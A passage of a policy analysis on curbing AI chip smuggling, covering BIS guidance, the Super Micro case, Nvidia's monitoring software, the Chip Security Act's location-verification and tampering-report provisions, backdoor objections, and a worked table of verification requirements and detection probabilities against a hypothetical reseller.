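Under BIS's red-flag guidance, a seller that doubts a buyer's power, cooling or space has to ask questions, but the guidance is less specific about which answers the seller should accept. In the Super Micro case, false leases allegedly helped to get shipments released. A stricter rule would require the electricity company to confirm directly to the seller that the site has at least a megawatt for every 100 servers. A seller either has this confirmation or doesn't, and to get a false one, the buyer would also have to deceive or corrupt the electricity company.

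The January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires exporters to certify that the recipient has "sufficient security procedures" and that an independent US laboratory has verified the chip's performance. The security condition is vague, and exporters could reasonably disagree about which procedures are sufficient. The performance condition is precise because laboratories can compare their measurements, but it is less useful against diversion because a chip's speed does not show who will use it.

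In November 2026, Nvidia made its monitoring software compulsory for some foreign cloud companies and said it would apply the Commerce Department's rental rules worldwide. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will also create a team for national security and global intelligence. According to TechRadar, a new chief compliance officer will report directly to Huang.

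The reporting line matters because the Super Micro defendants allegedly worked to get their own company's compliance holds lifted. A compliance officer who reports to the chief executive is harder for a sales manager to overrule. The chief executive can still overrule the officer, so the rules might also require that only the board can release a held shipment and that it record its reasons.

Much of Nvidia's announcement is hard for outsiders to test. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company gave no date for the software requirement and did not explain how it would verify location during audits. A testable version would require every chip on the invoice to send a signed reply from the declared site within 60 days of delivery, and would commit Nvidia to stop all further shipments to any customer that failed to meet this requirement.

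Sellers should also be careful with fixed thresholds, since a smuggler who knows the limit can stay within it, as may have happened with the eight-server order in Taiwan. A seller can add up orders from related companies and make site visits for a random share of the small orders.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) announced the bill's approval in committee on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. Huizenga's June text gives Commerce a year to require a security mechanism for controlled data-centre chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism must allow a reliable check of whether a chip has been diverted to a country under a US arms embargo or another country that Commerce names.

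Commerce could choose periodic on-site audits, regular statements from a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for, delay-based location checks, or another method that gives significant confidence. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, which would let it apply the 2024 idea of matching protection to the adversary. That approach would still have the weakness noted in 2024, that a chip may later pass to a more dangerous holder.

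Some of these options are much weaker than others. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a company could have time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection fits the Super Micro allegations. A statement from a US company counts only if the company or its subsidiary keeps continuous control of the chips, including repair and disposal. This requirement would suit a large American cloud company and exclude a reseller that ships chips to strangers. A smuggler with a US parent company could use this option if Commerce believed the company's claim to control the chips.

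The duty to report tampering has changed considerably since the original text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025), from Rep. Huizenga's office. That text would have given Commerce 180 days to require anyone with an export licence or other authorisation to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. A company that avoided looking for such information would have had little to report.

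The March 2026 committee text, which Rehman quotes, is stricter when a chip's location is unconfirmed. If a security mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, including because the chip does not respond, the company would have to report it after a reasonable time for checks and repairs. But Commerce would have a year instead of 180 days, and Huizenga's June version says only that the rule "may include" this duty, whereas the committee text says that it "includes" it.

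A strict duty would also need an accurate mechanism. The 2,980 failures in the earlier example, most of them false alarms, would come to almost 300 for each of the ten employees in the CBO estimate.

If the bill becomes law in December 2026 on the June timetable, Commerce would have to report its plans to Congress by July 2027, propose regulations by September and impose the first mechanisms by December. It could require improved mechanisms as late as December 2030, and could act before any of these deadlines. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put US companies at an undue disadvantage and other conditions are met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

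The June text would allow but not require Commerce to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user. This is a serious gap because random returns, inspections and delay checks all need a list of where each chip should be.

By November 2026 the Senate's version of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to work to keep the Senate's chip restrictions in the final version. Eastland reports that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed in early December to include the Act, and cites unnamed sources who said the Act had changed little in the negotiations. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. The negotiators had not yet released the final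 text, so its wording on tampering reports could differ from the June version.

### Would the Act create backdoors?

Opponents argued that the mechanisms might not work and would be dangerous if they did. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the group's president rejected mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that they could weaken global trust in US chips. The feasibility objection has since become much weaker. Newsroom America relays an MIT Technology Review report that Nvidia had privately told Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable. Later that month, Nvidia began requiring some customers to use its own monitoring software.

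The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objected to the bill's 2025 text, under which mechanisms would verify a chip's location anywhere in the world. That summer, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, which Nvidia said did not exist. China also benefits from suspicion of US chips, justified or not, because it is trying to replace them with its own.

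The danger a feature adds depends on what it can do. A delay check only requires the chip to sign a number, so a flaw in it might reveal the chip's location or let someone forge a reply, but would not necessarily let anyone stop the chip. An off-switch could let an attacker who stole the licensing key shut down legitimate data centres in many countries, and foreign buyers would have to trust the US government not to do the same in a dispute. The danger from software that reports a chip's status is in between, because a bug might give an intruder a way into the server it runs on.

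The sponsors responded by limiting what the bill requires. Huizenga's June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which would disable a chip outside a set area) or anything that meaningfully weakens cybersecurity. It also does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to the chip. Before adding stronger mechanisms, Commerce would have to examine whether they could introduce new weaknesses.

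This answers the objection to off-switches fairly well but not completely. The text says that the Act does not direct Commerce to require them, but it does not forbid Commerce from doing so under some other power. It also doesn't rule out ordinary bugs in the monitoring software. Outsiders can look for bugs in the program that Nvidia runs on customers' servers, since its source code is public, but they can't inspect the firmware and key storage in the same way.

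The limits also weaken enforcement. Without an off-switch or a region lock, the Act can help detect a diverted chip but can't stop a laboratory in Shenzhen from using it. It is therefore aimed mainly at people who fear discovery, such as the reseller in the earlier example.

### From one reseller to a list of requirements

That reseller stands to gain $8 million from his 800 chips and to lose $40 million if someone finds out, so a chance of discovery above 20% should deter him. These amounts are guesses, but aiming for a 90% chance leaves a margin, because that would deter him even if he had only $9 million to lose.

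The requirements follow from the points where his plan could fail.

| What he relies on | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The seller accepts a false end user | The seller visits the site and confirms its power supply with the electricity company | The seller refuses all of 20 test orders with invented end users |
| Nobody notices that the crates have left | Every chip on the invoice sends a signed reply from the declared site within 60 days, and regularly after that | The seller can account for all 800 serial numbers and orders a visit if more than eight fall silent in a year |
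| Replicas pass an inspection | An unannounced inspector picks at least 22 serial numbers and gets a signed reply from each chip | Inspectors detect a planted 10% of replicas in nine trials out of ten |
| Copied keys answer for missing chips | Each chip has its own key, and copying it takes more than $10,000 of work | An independent laboratory tries to copy the keys of 20 chips and reports the cost |
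| False alarms hide the real ones | Fewer than one honest chip in 500 fails the location check after repeated attempts | None of 1,500 chips at known sites fails |
| He can walk away from his company | A new buyer without substantial assets leaves a deposit | The deposit exceeds his expected gain divided by the chance of discovery |

The 20 test orders would provide an estimate of how often a seller accepts false buyers, which researchers could only guess at in 2023. A seller who accepts 14% of false buyers would refuse all 20 orders only about 5% of the time. Refusing all 20 is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 14%, as long as the sales staff can't recognise the tests and the test buyers are as convincing as real smugglers.

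Sixty days is long enough for the reseller to get every server to China before the first reply is due, but the deadline means he will have to explain the missing replies afterwards. At the failure rate measured at the US supercomputing centre, an honest owner of 800 chips would see about four fail each year. If failures are independent, more than eight would fail in only about one year in a hundred, so a count above eight justifies a visit.

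The inspection has to work even if only 80 chips, a tenth of the total, have been diverted. Twenty-two random checks have a 90% chance of including at least one missing chip, since 0.9²² is about 0.10. An inspector who looked only at the outside of the machines and recognised one replica in five would need about 114 checks for the same chance of detection.

The $10,000 figure for copying a key is his profit per chip, $8 million divided by 800. If the work costs more than that per chip, he loses money unless his customer covers the cost. A state-backed customer might pay, and the requirement would then have to reflect what the chip is worth to that customer, which is at least $40,000 and possibly much more. The laboratory should therefore report its costs, including how much of the work it has to repeat on each chip, and not just whether the chip passed.

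The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how many cases officials can investigate. If 1,000 of 100,000 exported chips are in China and all of them fail, and one in 500 of the others fails wrongly, about five out of six failures are real. If the false failure rate were one in 500, a trial of 1,500 chips would produce at least one false failure about 95% of the time. But chips in the same building tend to pass or fail together, so the trial has to cover many buildings, including some with poor network connections.

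The deposit is meant to deter a reseller who has no business to lose. If the chance of discovery is 90%, the deposit must exceed $8.9 million, about 28% of the order. An honest buyer would get it back after the chips had responded reliably for perhaps two years. At 5% interest, tying up that money would cost the buyer about $445,000 a year, or 1.4% of the price of the chips.
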